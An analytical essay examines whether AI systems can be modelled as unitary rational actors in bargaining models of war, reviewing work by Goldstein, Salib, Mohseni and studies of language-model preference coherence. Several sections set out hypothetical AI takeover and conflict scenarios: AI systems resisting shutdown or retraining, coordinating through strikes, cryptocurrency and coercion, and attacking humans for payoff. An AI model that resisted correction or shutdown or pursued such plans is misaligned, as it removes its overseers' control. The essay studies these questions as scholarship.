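# Limits of treating AI systems as unitary rational actors in war-bargaining models

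## What does the bargaining model of war assume about the parties?

The bargaining model of war is political science's leading account of why armed conflicts break out. Fighting destroys things both sides want, so political scientists who use the model explain a war by asking what kept the sides from settling beforehand. The model assumes that each side is a unitary rational actor, meaning a party that has one decision-maker, ranks outcomes consistently, persists over time, and uses force only by choice.

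Theorists built the model for states. Since 2024 several authors, including the philosopher Simon Goldstein, have applied it to a possible conflict between advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and humanity. Critics answer that the model may not suit AI systems, because they run as many copies and successive versions, can do harm by accident, and may lack stable long-term goals. Whether these objections defeat the argument depends on which steps of the model require each part of the assumption that the parties are unitary rational actors.

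### The puzzle

Older explanations of war looked for a motive. A state wanted territory or status, judged the prize worth fighting for, and attacked. But many pairs of states have something to fight over, and few of them fight, so a theory of war also has to explain why a particular quarrel did not end in a deal. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, trace how this question displaced the search for motives from the mid-1990s on and came to fill widely used textbooks.

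The economist Thomas Schelling described conflicts as bargaining situations as early as 1960, but the political scientist James Fearon gave this idea its present form. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) observed that as long as both sides lose something by fighting, both would have done better to reach the same result without a war. This is true even if the losses are small or the winner comes out ahead, and both sides know it before the war starts. Saying that a government expected the gains to outweigh the losses therefore explains very little, because a settlement that copied the likely result would have brought the same gains with smaller losses.

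Fearon applies the same test to two other familiar explanations. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, explains why nothing stops them from fighting, but not why they would choose an option that harms them both. Fear of a rising rival is also incomplete as an explanation. The rival has good reason to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so the explanation must also show why it doesn't make enough concessions to the worried state to prevent one.

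### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys 0.2 of the prize, and each has a 0.5 chance of winning the remaining 0.8. Each can therefore expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. These two payoffs are the disagreement point, which is what the parties get on average if they reach no agreement. They add up to 0.8, and the other 0.2 is lost to both parties.

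A should therefore prefer any peaceful share above 0.4 to war. B should prefer any peaceful split that leaves B more than 0.4, which means A gets less than 0.6. Both should therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. These splits make up the bargaining range.

For the general case, write p for A's chance of winning, d for the fraction of the prize that war destroys, and x for A's share in a peaceful deal. This is the version in Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*. A prefers the deal when

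x > p(1 − d).

B keeps 1 − x, and prefers the deal when

1 − x > (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the same as x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

B's share from war is (1 − p)(1 − d), so the upper limit on A's share is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). This equals p(1 − d) + d, which is the lower limit plus d, so the range is always as wide as the fraction that war would destroy. A change in the balance of power moves the range but does not change its width. If A would win nine wars in ten, for example, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92, which is still 0.2 wide. Strength therefore determines who gets more in a settlement but does not, by itself, affect whether there is a war.

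Fearon's own version subtracts a separate cost from each side's expected winnings, so the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. In his example, two players divide $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance at the whole sum. Each expects $30 from fighting, so both do better with any whole-dollar split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. The two versions agree if c<sub>A</sub> = pd and c<sub>B</sub> = (1 − p)d. Fearon's costs are relative to the stakes, so two states with almost nothing to gain from each other have high costs in this sense even if the war itself would do little damage.

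Fearon names three conditions for the result: there is one true probability that A would win, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the parties can divide the prize as finely as they please. A more recent survey by the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, gives a longer list of its simplifications, including two unitary actors, no misperceptions, no bounded rationality (limits on how well a party can reason), and war as a costly lottery that ends the game. They add that other researchers have relaxed every one of these.

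Both sides may prefer some deals to war and still not reach one. In the simplest version of the bargaining, B makes one offer, and A accepts it or fights. If both know all the numbers, B offers A 0.4 or slightly more. A accepts, and B keeps about 0.6 instead of the 0.4 it would get from war. Powell shows that B prefers this deal to war however much it has to concede, because A ends up no better off than in a war and B keeps everything saved by not fighting. Rational parties in this game therefore fight only if they lack full information or their deals might not hold.

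### Why bargaining fails

Fearon finds three things that can go wrong without anyone being irrational.

The first is private information, meaning that one party knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, together with a reason to bluff. Suppose B does not know whether A is an even match, with a 0.5 chance of winning, or a strong opponent, with a 0.75 chance. An evenly matched A will settle for 0.4, while a strong A will hold out for 0.6. B can offer 0.6, which either kind of A accepts, and keep 0.4. Offering 0.4 instead leaves B with 0.6 if A is an even match, but only 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 if A is strong and fights. If B puts the chance of a strong A at 30 percent, the low offer is worth 0.48 to B on average, compared with 0.4 for the high offer. A rational B therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 30 percent risk of war, even though in either case there are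 deals that both would prefer to war.

If A tells B that it is strong, B has no reason to believe it, because an evenly matched A would gain 0.2 by passing for strong. Fearon proves a version of this for a game in which the informed side can announce anything at no cost. Unless the other side picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war does not change. Only costly signals, such as mobilising troops, carry information, because a weaker or less determined party would be reluctant to send them. Many of these signals themselves raise the risk of war.

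Fearon's main example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows the same problem, but about military strength rather than resolve. Russian leaders were nearly certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at even. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because no one would have believed a mere claim that its army was good, and explaining its war plan would have ruined the plan.

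Secrets about military strength threaten peace more than secrets about how much a party minds fighting. Baliga and Sjöström explain that if the parties agree on the odds of winning and hide only how much they mind fighting, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to military strength and every type of party will accept. If the parties hide their strength, there may be no split that every type will accept, and then no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

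The second cause is a commitment problem, in which a deal better than war exists but at least one party cannot be trusted to keep it later. In *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?*, Johnson (2026) uses a used-car sale to explain the model to military officers, but concedes that the comparison fails here because a court will enforce a sales contract and states have no equivalent. Fearon compares states to two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

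For example, if striking first raises either side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65, a surprise attack is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to whichever side launches it. A settlement would have to give each side at least 0.52 to keep both from attacking, but the whole prize is worth only 1. Both sides would still do better with an even split than with the war they expect if they attack together, but neither can be relied on to keep to such a deal. Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common. Even in July 1914, European leaders did not think that one side would always want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

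Power shifts, which are changes over time in each party's chance of winning a war, matter more in practice. They can lead to preventive war, in which a declining party attacks before its rival grows stronger. The rising party would promise to keep its demands modest in exchange for peace now, but both sides can see that it will have reason to ask for more once it is strong. Fearon derives an inequality for how large the decline must be, and stresses that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. A concession can also shift power by itself. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to press for more. The result was a war that both sides had wished to avoid. Powell shows that first strikes, outside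 shifts in power and strategic concessions all work through the same mechanism, a large and rapid change in what each side could get by fighting.

Fearon's last cause of war is an indivisible prize. Rational parties may fight if no available settlement falls inside the bargaining range. For example, only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne, and a dispute over which one helped cause the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon found this explanation logically sound but weak in practice, since states can add payments to a deal or link the dispute to other issues, and could in principle take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts.

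Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause. Suppose A and B toss a fair coin for the throne. Each has an expected payoff of 0.5 from the toss, compared with 0.4 from fighting, so both do better than they would in a war even though the throne stays undivided. But the loser may then refuse to accept the result, which is a commitment problem. Powell's account is persuasive, and it leaves two basic causes.

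Neither cause is enough to predict which crisis will end in war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. When applied to AI, the model can at best show when a peaceful settlement becomes hard to reach.

### What Fearon left out

Fearon's article opens with three possible explanations for why wars happen despite their costs. First, people, including leaders, may be irrational, and their biases may lead them to neglect the costs of a war or misjudge how their actions will produce one. Second, leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Third, rational leaders may weigh all the costs and fight anyway, which is the only explanation Fearon takes up.

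Fearon did not base this choice on a belief that the other two are rare. In a footnote he calls the mechanism of leaders who escape the costs "very important empirically", and says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for the article's subject, but too cumbersome. The word "unitary" matters because a leader who profits from a war while others bear the costs may be rational, but then no single party both decides and bears the costs.

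Fearon had two reasons for the narrow focus. The first concerned neorealism, which finds the causes of war in the international system rather than in human nature or the make-up of particular states. If rational states never had a reason to fight, neorealism could not explain war, so Fearon wanted to know what such a reason would look like. The second was about method. Fearon writes in the conclusion that irrationality and domestic politics are "doubtless" important, but that nobody can say how important until someone has worked out how war happens in the ideal case without them.

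Fearon's article gives a small example of how the rational model might reveal something that would otherwise go unnoticed. If secrets about military strength often caused wars, a rational leader facing a stubborn opponent in a crisis should sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than expected, and diplomatic records should show leaders reasoning this way. Fearon did not know of a single clear case, although leaders routinely revise their views of an opponent's resolve. That would suggest that disagreements about strength come more from the difficulty of predicting a war than from hidden facts.

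The unitary rational actor began as a baseline. Fearon offers no evidence that states, or anything else, are such actors, and later work has continued to question the assumption. Lake and Wan name the rationality of decision-makers as the main challenge to the theory. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, an earlier study of the Iraq War, Lake (2010) credited the theory with directing attention to commitment and information problems, but objected that domestic interests had shaped the war and that both governments had shown biases in their decisions.

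### Four assumptions in one phrase

A party can fit one part of the phrase "unitary rational actor" and fail another, and the parts enter the model at different steps.

The model assumes that each side has one decision-maker. It uses a single number, 0.4, for what A expects from war, and it assumes that whoever chooses for A also bears A's losses. It also assumes that A's acceptance ends the dispute for everyone on A's side. Powell shows that dropping the assumption of a single decision-maker can change the outcome. In one of his models, a state consists of two factions, and the faction in power is more likely to stay there if it fights and wins than if it settles. It may then choose a war that the same state, as a single actor, would have avoided. Fearon also departs from the assumption when he discusses leaders who make a threat credible by making it in public, so that backing down would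 hurt them at home. He notes that such a leader is an agent acting for an audience, which a purely unitary state does not have.

The two inequalities assume that each party ranks outcomes consistently. A prefers any share above 0.4 to war only if A gives the same answer whenever the question comes up and however B phrases it. Otherwise the range has no fixed lower end, and B cannot know what to offer. The ranking must also cover gambles, since war is one. A may want anything, however unwise or unkind, as long as A wants it consistently.

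Rationality in Fearon's sense also covers beliefs. Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that two rational parties with the same information will reach the same estimate of who would win. A disagreement about strength must therefore come from private information. Without Harsanyi's assumption, both sides could look at the same facts and each feel sure of victory. In the $100 game, each would then hold out for at least $80, and no split could satisfy both.

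Persistence matters much more in a repeated game than in a one-shot game, where the party that accepts the deal only has to still exist when it receives its share. In a repeated game, each party adds up its shares from every period from now on, multiplying each share by a discount factor once for each period of delay. The discount factor is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the party values the next period relative to this one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady share of 0.5 per period is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 in total. The sum makes sense only if the party that values the later shares is the same party that decides now.

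In his analysis of commitment problems, Fearon explicitly assumes that "motivations never change" and that each side understands the other's motives perfectly. Under these assumptions, if the parties still cannot trust each other, the reason must be their changing power rather than doubts about what they will want. Fearon knew that real states also worry that each other's motives will change, but he treated this as a separate source of mistrust. It would matter again if a party's aims might change, or if a successor with different aims might replace it.

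The last assumption, that parties use force only by choice, lets the argument move from "both prefer a deal" to "there is no war". In the model, war happens because someone turned down an offer or decided to attack. Baliga and Sjöström mention another way war can start, when a faulty warning system leads a country to launch its missiles because it wrongly believes a war has already begun, but they leave this to another author's chapter.

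Their own model includes a milder kind of accident, in which neither side wants war but each chooses a move that risks it. Each side tries to lock itself into a demand, for example by sending soldiers into disputed land, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. When both sides try, both succeed with probability q², and war follows because neither can back down. They cite the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s, where France and Britain sent expeditions and built forts to stake their claims. Local commanders then took actions that neither government had foreseen, and the two countries ended up at war. The case strains the first assumption as much as the last, because the men who started the shooting were not the ones bargaining.

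### Why AI systems are a hard case

Most of the AI systems in this debate are large language models, or agents that run on them. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the trained numbers that define it, which its developer can copy exactly. An instance is one running process of a model with its own context, the text and data it is working from. A "copy" is another instance of the same weights. Versions are successive models in a series, each with its own weights. Thousands of instances can run at once, and each can accept or refuse a request separately, which puts the assumption of a single decision-maker in doubt. The same weights can produce different answers to the same question, or to a rewording of it, so the ranking of outcomes may not be consistent. A developer may retire a version within months, long before a lasting agreement has delivered its benefits. An instance can also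 do serious damage through an ordinary mistake, without any decision to use force.

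## Who is the AI party in existing models of conflict with humans?

*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025), published in *AI & Society*, was the first detailed application of the bargaining model to AI. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human workers across much of the economy. Goldstein assumes that these systems have goals that conflict with human goals, can anticipate and plan around what others will do, and have roughly human-level power.

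The assumption about power restricts the argument to AI systems roughly comparable in power to humans. Much weaker systems would pose little risk. Vastly stronger ones would lose almost nothing by fighting, so they would have little reason to bargain, and the model would explain little about their behavior.

### Goldstein's three causes of war

Goldstein first considers disagreement about who would win. Scores on AI tests do not convert into odds of military victory, and researchers have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals. Humans and AI have never fought a war that either could learn from, and weapons that work on people, such as germs or gas, may not affect computers. Goldstein argues that even if both sides find the odds equally hard to estimate, they may still disagree, because they may draw different conclusions from the same data, either side may bluff, and many people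 will be overconfident because they cannot imagine AI as anything but an obedient tool.

For example, if war would destroy 0.2 of the prize and humans are certain they would win, they expect 0.8 from fighting. The AI side would prefer the remaining 0.2 to war only if it thought its chance of winning was below 25 percent, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

Fearon's model of rational parties leaves out overconfidence and different readings of the same evidence. Goldstein's case for information failures therefore depends partly on the parties not being fully rational.

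Power shifts are the second cause. Language models have improved predictably as developers trained them with more data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared suddenly. AI systems may also speed up the development of more capable AI. Goldstein considers sudden jumps especially dangerous, because rational parties may still be able to reach a bargain during a gradual shift. Some concessions would themselves shift power, as ceding the islands that Stalin wanted from Finland would have. A compromise that lets AI systems improve themselves a little would make them slightly stronger, while accepting an off-switch would weaken them.

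The third cause is a shortage of focal points. A focal point is an option that people settle on without discussing it, because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it. When people can win a prize by all naming the same positive number, they tend to say 1. Schelling, who developed the idea, argued that limits on war work the same way. Armies stop at a coastline, or refrain from using gas, because each side expects the other to recognise that limit.

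Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Many of the familiar limits on conduct in war depend on symmetry between the two sides. An army that spares enemy civilians can hope that the enemy will spare its own, but AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. Their data centres may stand inside human cities, where an attack would kill many people.

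Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but in the game, a side that breaks the limits while the other keeps them does worse, earning 0.3 instead of 0.4. The difficulty is finding limits that both sides recognise. A lack of focal points also affects how destructive a war becomes more than whether it starts.

Most of Goldstein's remedies address these causes. Humans could reduce disagreement about the odds by measuring AI capabilities better, running war games, and designing AI systems that analyse information as people do. They could limit power shifts by capping the growth of capabilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. They could create focal points by separating military from civilian AI or giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Goldstein also revives a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard for published "price lists", which here might match each human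 city to a computing cluster. Trade and democratic institutions that include AI systems might also help, since trading partners seem less likely to fight and democracies almost never fight each other.

### Does the AI side need a government?

The argument presupposes that AI systems form a side. Goldstein raises an objection to this assumption, asking how AI systems without a government could coordinate well enough to threaten humanity.

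The AI party might be a government formed by AI systems. They could poll each other online, pool money through cryptocurrencies, and use cyberattacks to punish systems that refuse to cooperate. In Goldstein's scenario, AI workers first go on strike against the companies that use them, then pay jointly for things that benefit them all, such as research on AI capabilities. Later they set up voting rules and police forces for their own protection, and eventually they collect taxes by force. Alternatively, large corporations run by AI systems might reach a similar level of power.

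The other answer is that AI systems could fight a war without a government. Most wars today are civil wars, and Goldstein suggests that humans and AI systems could come to resemble two ethnic groups in one country, especially if humans treat AI systems as slaves. Even poorly coordinated AI systems might wage a guerrilla campaign, and in a weak state they might win and found their own state.

Goldstein concludes from this that the analysis covers a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents, and a union of dissimilar ones. On this view, the agents' structure matters less than the structure of the game they play.

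Both answers show at most that AI systems could gather enough power to fight. The bargaining model also requires a party that can settle, so that accepting an offer ends the dispute. A government that taxes and polices AI systems could presumably make them keep a deal. A scattered guerrilla movement might sabotage power grids for years yet have no one who could accept an offer for the rest. The civil-war case therefore makes conflict without a government more plausible, but does so by dropping the single decision-maker the model relies on.

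Goldstein's remedies also imply that the structure of the AI party matters. One proposal is to build AI systems with many different architectures, so that they think very differently and find it hard to act together. Goldstein borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob cannot coordinate. A related proposal would give each AI system a strong national identity, so that it sides with its own state. Neither proposal would help if identical agents and dissimilar ones posed the same problem.

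Goldstein could reply that coordination only changes the AI side's chance of winning, which the model already includes. That is a fair answer about fighting strength, but it does not help with reaching a settlement, because a promise from nineteen members of a group does not bind the twentieth.

Some of the remedies also conflict. An AI state would give humans a party to negotiate with, while dividing AI systems among human states would remove it. Goldstein offers these as separate options, so listing both is consistent. But choosing between them requires deciding whether humans are safer facing one AI party or many, and the bargaining model can't be used to settle that if it assumes a single party from the start.

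### Is rationality the worst case?

Goldstein assumes that both sides will mostly act rationally, and calls the analysis a "worst-case scenario" because it suggests that war may occur even if each side plays its best strategy. This label misdescribes the danger, because fully rational parties would avoid wars caused by blunders and malfunctions, and so should be the easiest to keep at peace. Rationality is a worst case only for the argument that war is likely, because it rules out the easiest explanations for war.

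Goldstein may mean that rational causes set a minimum level of risk, and irrational and accidental causes add to it. That would follow if irrationality could only add wars, but it might also prevent some. Suppose that rational causes create a 10 percent chance of war and accidents create an independent 5 percent chance. The total chance of war is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5 percent. Now suppose that the unreliability behind the accidents also makes AI systems worse at pursuing long-term aims, which halves the risk from rational causes to 5 percent. The total is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75 percent, slightly lower than the 10 percent for parties that are rational and never have accidents.

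These numbers are invented, and others would give a higher total. Whether departures from rationality raise or lower the total depends on how AI systems actually fall short of it, so an analysis that assumes rational parties gives neither a maximum nor a minimum.

Goldstein briefly lists some causes of war that do not fit the model of two rational parties. AI systems may force people to decide so quickly that they make more mistakes. Human leaders might also start a war against AI to distract voters from unemployment, much as some scholars think Argentina's rulers used the Falklands War in 1982. Such a leader could be rational but would not be acting for humanity as a whole.

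### A game with two moves

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib also developed a simpler model. It starts from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from the company's, and the police and courts would support the company. The system has reason to resist because it cannot achieve its goals after a shutdown.

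Each side can attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutdown, retraining and total control, while an AI attack includes anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker would try to disempower the other side permanently, because a partial attack would invite retaliation. The payoffs are as follows, with the humans' payoff first.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
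|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. The same payoffs apply to AIs. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on how the payoffs rank, not on their exact size. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

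The game leaves out offers and counteroffers, so neither side can propose a split of the prize. The two sides still face a commitment problem, because both would gain from mutual restraint but neither would keep a promise of it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that many small trades could make continued peace worth more than a successful attack. They expect less from a bare right not to be deleted, because it would help AIs only at humans' expense and humans would be tempted to withdraw it.

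Political scientists routinely model a whole state as one player, and Salib and Goldstein model AI the same way. They add that for AI this may not even be a simplification. They argue that if copies of a system have identical goals and can coordinate, they are in effect a single decision-maker, but those two conditions may not hold. They also think the first AGI might draw investment away from potential rivals, but they offer no evidence for this and themselves describe several companies racing to build AGI.

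Coordination among copies could also undermine their solution. They oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, because AIs that could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves might no longer have a reason to keep the peace in exchange for contract and property rights. Such coordination would justify modelling AIs as one player, but it would also make peace harder to sustain.

The human side is not a unitary actor either. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI company gets the benefits of a shutdown, while AI retaliation could harm everyone. Suppose that shutting down a system is worth 10 to the company and carries a 5 percent chance of retaliation that would cause humanity a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 50, but if the company bears only a hundredth of it, its own expected loss is 0.5, so it goes ahead. A single actor who bore the whole loss would not. Fearon set aside cases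 like this, in which a leader decides on war while others bear the losses.

A critic of the game objects that the first AGI will face a particular company or government rather than a united humanity, and changes the payoffs accordingly. In the critic's example, a new AGI depends on the company that built it for computing power and maintenance. The AGI gets a payoff of 1,500 if it destroys a company that leaves it alone, but 4,000 if neither attacks. The company also does better when neither attacks than when it attacks, so peace can last if each expects the other to keep it. Once the AGI can survive without the company, its payoff from a successful attack rises to 5,000. It then does better by attacking whatever the company does, and the company's best response is to attack as well.

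The critic is right that humanity will not make these decisions as a single body. But the outcome changes because the critic assumes that the AGI relies heavily on human labour and infrastructure, not because of who the human player is. With the same assumption, the critic gets a similar result for a united humanity. Every game the critic works through also still has a single AGI player.

### Populations without a leader

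Mohseni (2026) offers a more modest defence of the two-party model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Mohseni asks whether peaceful dealings with highly capable AI would leave humans better off than they were before AI. The parties are two populations, neither of which needs a government. One is all humans, and the other is all AI systems in use at a given time, including copies and variants of the same model.

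According to Mohseni, bargaining theory requires only that the two populations can have different preferences, that each can affect the other's payoff, and that the way they divide resources depends on the disagreement point. They do not have to negotiate, and disagreement can mean that they stop cooperating rather than go to war.

Mohseni infers preferences from behaviour. If AI systems reliably act in ways that get them more computing power, the model treats the AI population as preferring more of it, whatever goes on inside the systems. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar approach to minds, which he called "the intentional stance".

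Mohseni gives an example of a large change that happened without a leader, a negotiation or a war. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Their numbers had depended on people needing their work.

The approach also shows that a peaceful deal can leave humans worse off than they were before AI, which a comparison of peace with war can miss. If humans would lose half of what they had before AI in a breakdown of cooperation, bargaining guarantees them only the other half. They would prefer a deal that leaves them with 60 percent to a breakdown, but they would still have less than before AI. In Mohseni's model, an AI side that does not care about humans gives them resources only because it needs what they supply or because they can make it worse off.

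Mohseni clearly drops one of the four assumptions behind the unitary rational actor, that parties use force only by choice. Humans can lose land or energy because AI systems outbid them, without anyone deciding to attack. Mohseni also does not assume that AI systems are organised under a single decision-maker, but most of the mathematics still gives the AI population one payoff function. The main exceptions are the results in which AI variants compete with one another. A separate result divides humans into groups by whether they control something AI needs, but still treats the AI side as one party.

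Mohseni still assumes that the AI side ranks outcomes consistently, because the model calculates the agreed split by comparing how much each side gains from every possible division. Mohseni also assumes a weaker form of persistence. The AI population can outlast any of its members, but the result on when humans would halt AI development assumes that the AI side cares about humans as much after that decision as before it.

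Without a single decision-maker, the AI party may not rank deals consistently, even if each group within it does. Suppose three equally large groups of AI systems, Red, Green and Blue, compare deals X, Y and Z. Red ranks them X, Y, Z, Green ranks them Y, Z, X, and Blue ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the majority has no favourite and humans could not tell which deal to offer. Mohseni mostly avoids this problem by having humans and AI divide a single resource. An AI side that does not care about humans wants as much of it as it can get without losing their help. The problem would return if a deal also had to determine which AI systems got what.

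Inferring preferences from behaviour also requires each system to behave consistently. Mohseni cites experiments in which AI systems acted as if they had goals their developers had not intended. But a system that acts this way in one experiment can still choose differently when someone rewords the question. Its behaviour then does not reveal a preference ranking on which a bargain could be based.

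## Do AI systems have preferences that a bargain could work on?

Suppose war is worth 0.4 to an AI system and humans offer it 0.5. The bargaining model predicts that the system will accept, but only if its preferences meet three conditions. The system must consistently rank 0.5 above 0.4, so that its answer doesn't change when someone repeats the question or improves the offer. The ranking must also motivate it, because humans gain nothing by promising an outcome that the system says it prefers but won't act to get. Finally, the ranking must stay the same across contexts, because a system that accepts a deal in a negotiation has to keep it later while doing other work.

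Researchers have tested all three in language models. The evidence is strongest for consistency and weakest for motivation.

### Consistent rankings

The best-known evidence for consistent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of written outcomes from a list of about 500, which included receiving money and saving lives. They then fitted a Thurstonian utility model, which gives each outcome an average utility and a spread. The chance of choosing A over B depends on how far A's average is above or below B's, relative to their combined spread. If A's average is higher by exactly the combined spread, the language model should choose A about 84 percent of the time.

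One list of utilities predicted most of a model's choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fit improved with model size and held up when Mazeika and colleagues reworded the questions, translated them into seven languages or put unrelated text in front of them.

Forced choices can make preferences look stronger than they are, because a model with no preference between the outcomes must still choose one. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) cites an experiment by other researchers that added a neutral option to comparisons between the lives of people from different countries. GPT-4o chose the neutral option every time.

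Graham and colleagues tried to rule out indifference and ambiguity by writing 175 short questions that had either high stakes or a clearly acceptable answer. One was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and another was what the model would do if it could copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. They asked each of 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models every question 20 times, then had another model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together.

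The score is the effective number of positions a model takes per question. A model that gives the same position in all 20 answers scores 1, one that splits evenly between two positions scores 2, and one that gives a single contrary answer scores about 1.22. The 16 models averaged 1.06, and each kept to one position on at least 71 percent of the questions.

Narrowly fine-tuned models were far less consistent. These are versions of GPT-4.1 trained further on one kind of material, such as code with hidden security flaws. The model trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions per question, and when Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, so this result complicates applying the bargaining model. Goldstein assumes an AI side with stable goals that conflict with human ones,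 but some of the models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned hold few stable positions.

The ordinary models' good scores also need some caution. Graham and colleagues say that a low score does not prove that a model is coherent, and that developers train models to give particular answers to many of the questions. Coherence on a question with one acceptable answer, such as whether to drive after four beers, may not carry over to dividing a prize, which can be done in many acceptable ways.

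In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test, checking whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making 100 seven-rung ladders. Sixteen model configurations then compared every rung with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are consistent, a higher rung should never win less often than a lower one against the same outcome. On average, only 59.5 percent of the comparisons passed. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1 percent.

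When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97 percent of the time. The contradictions appeared when they compared the rungs with something else.

This test is strict because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up had an independent 8 percent chance of a dip, only about 61 percent of ladders would pass, which is close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found. Most of the results still moved in the right direction overall. A much better offer should usually have a better chance of acceptance, but a slightly better one might have a worse chance. That is a problem for negotiators, who tend to close the last gap with small concessions.

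Larger models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3 percent of the time with reasoning on, compared with 58.6 percent for the full-sized GPT-5.4. Reasoning helped more than size did, raising the smallest model in the family from 25.3 to 58.2 percent. Consistency also varied by subject, and with reasoning on, models averaged 89 percent on outcomes about life and species but 39 percent on personal freedom. A settlement between humans and AI would probably have to cover who may restrict or shut down whom, which looks closer to personal freedom.

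Economists have found more consistent preferences in a narrower setting. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. Every model preferred portfolios with clearly better return and risk, and the models' rankings were rarely circular. But adding a third, plainly worse portfolio often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Their order usually stayed the same, so the change affected choices only when a model was close to indifferent between them.

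Bargaining tends to push parties close to indifference between peace and war. In the simple version of the model, humans offer the AI side just enough to make peace slightly better than war. If the AI then wrongly chooses war, it loses almost nothing, while humans lose everything they would have saved by avoiding the war.

Buchanan and Foster also found that all 12 models were risk-averse. If this extended to war, it would make a settlement easier, because war is a gamble. Suppose war gives an AI an even chance of winning a 0.8 share of what is in dispute and otherwise getting nothing, and the AI values any share at its square root. War is then worth 0.5 × √0.8 ≈ 0.447 to it, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.2. It would accept any settlement above 0.2, whereas a risk-neutral system would need at least 0.4. Nobody has shown that risk aversion in portfolio choices carries over to conflict,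 and Buchanan and Foster changed a model's attitude to risk by fine-tuning it.

### Rankings that motivate

An AI system may rank outcomes consistently without that ranking affecting what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering language models outcomes that the models had ranked highly.

Seven models first made the usual forced choices, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Judges who could not see the prompts compared the two pieces of work.

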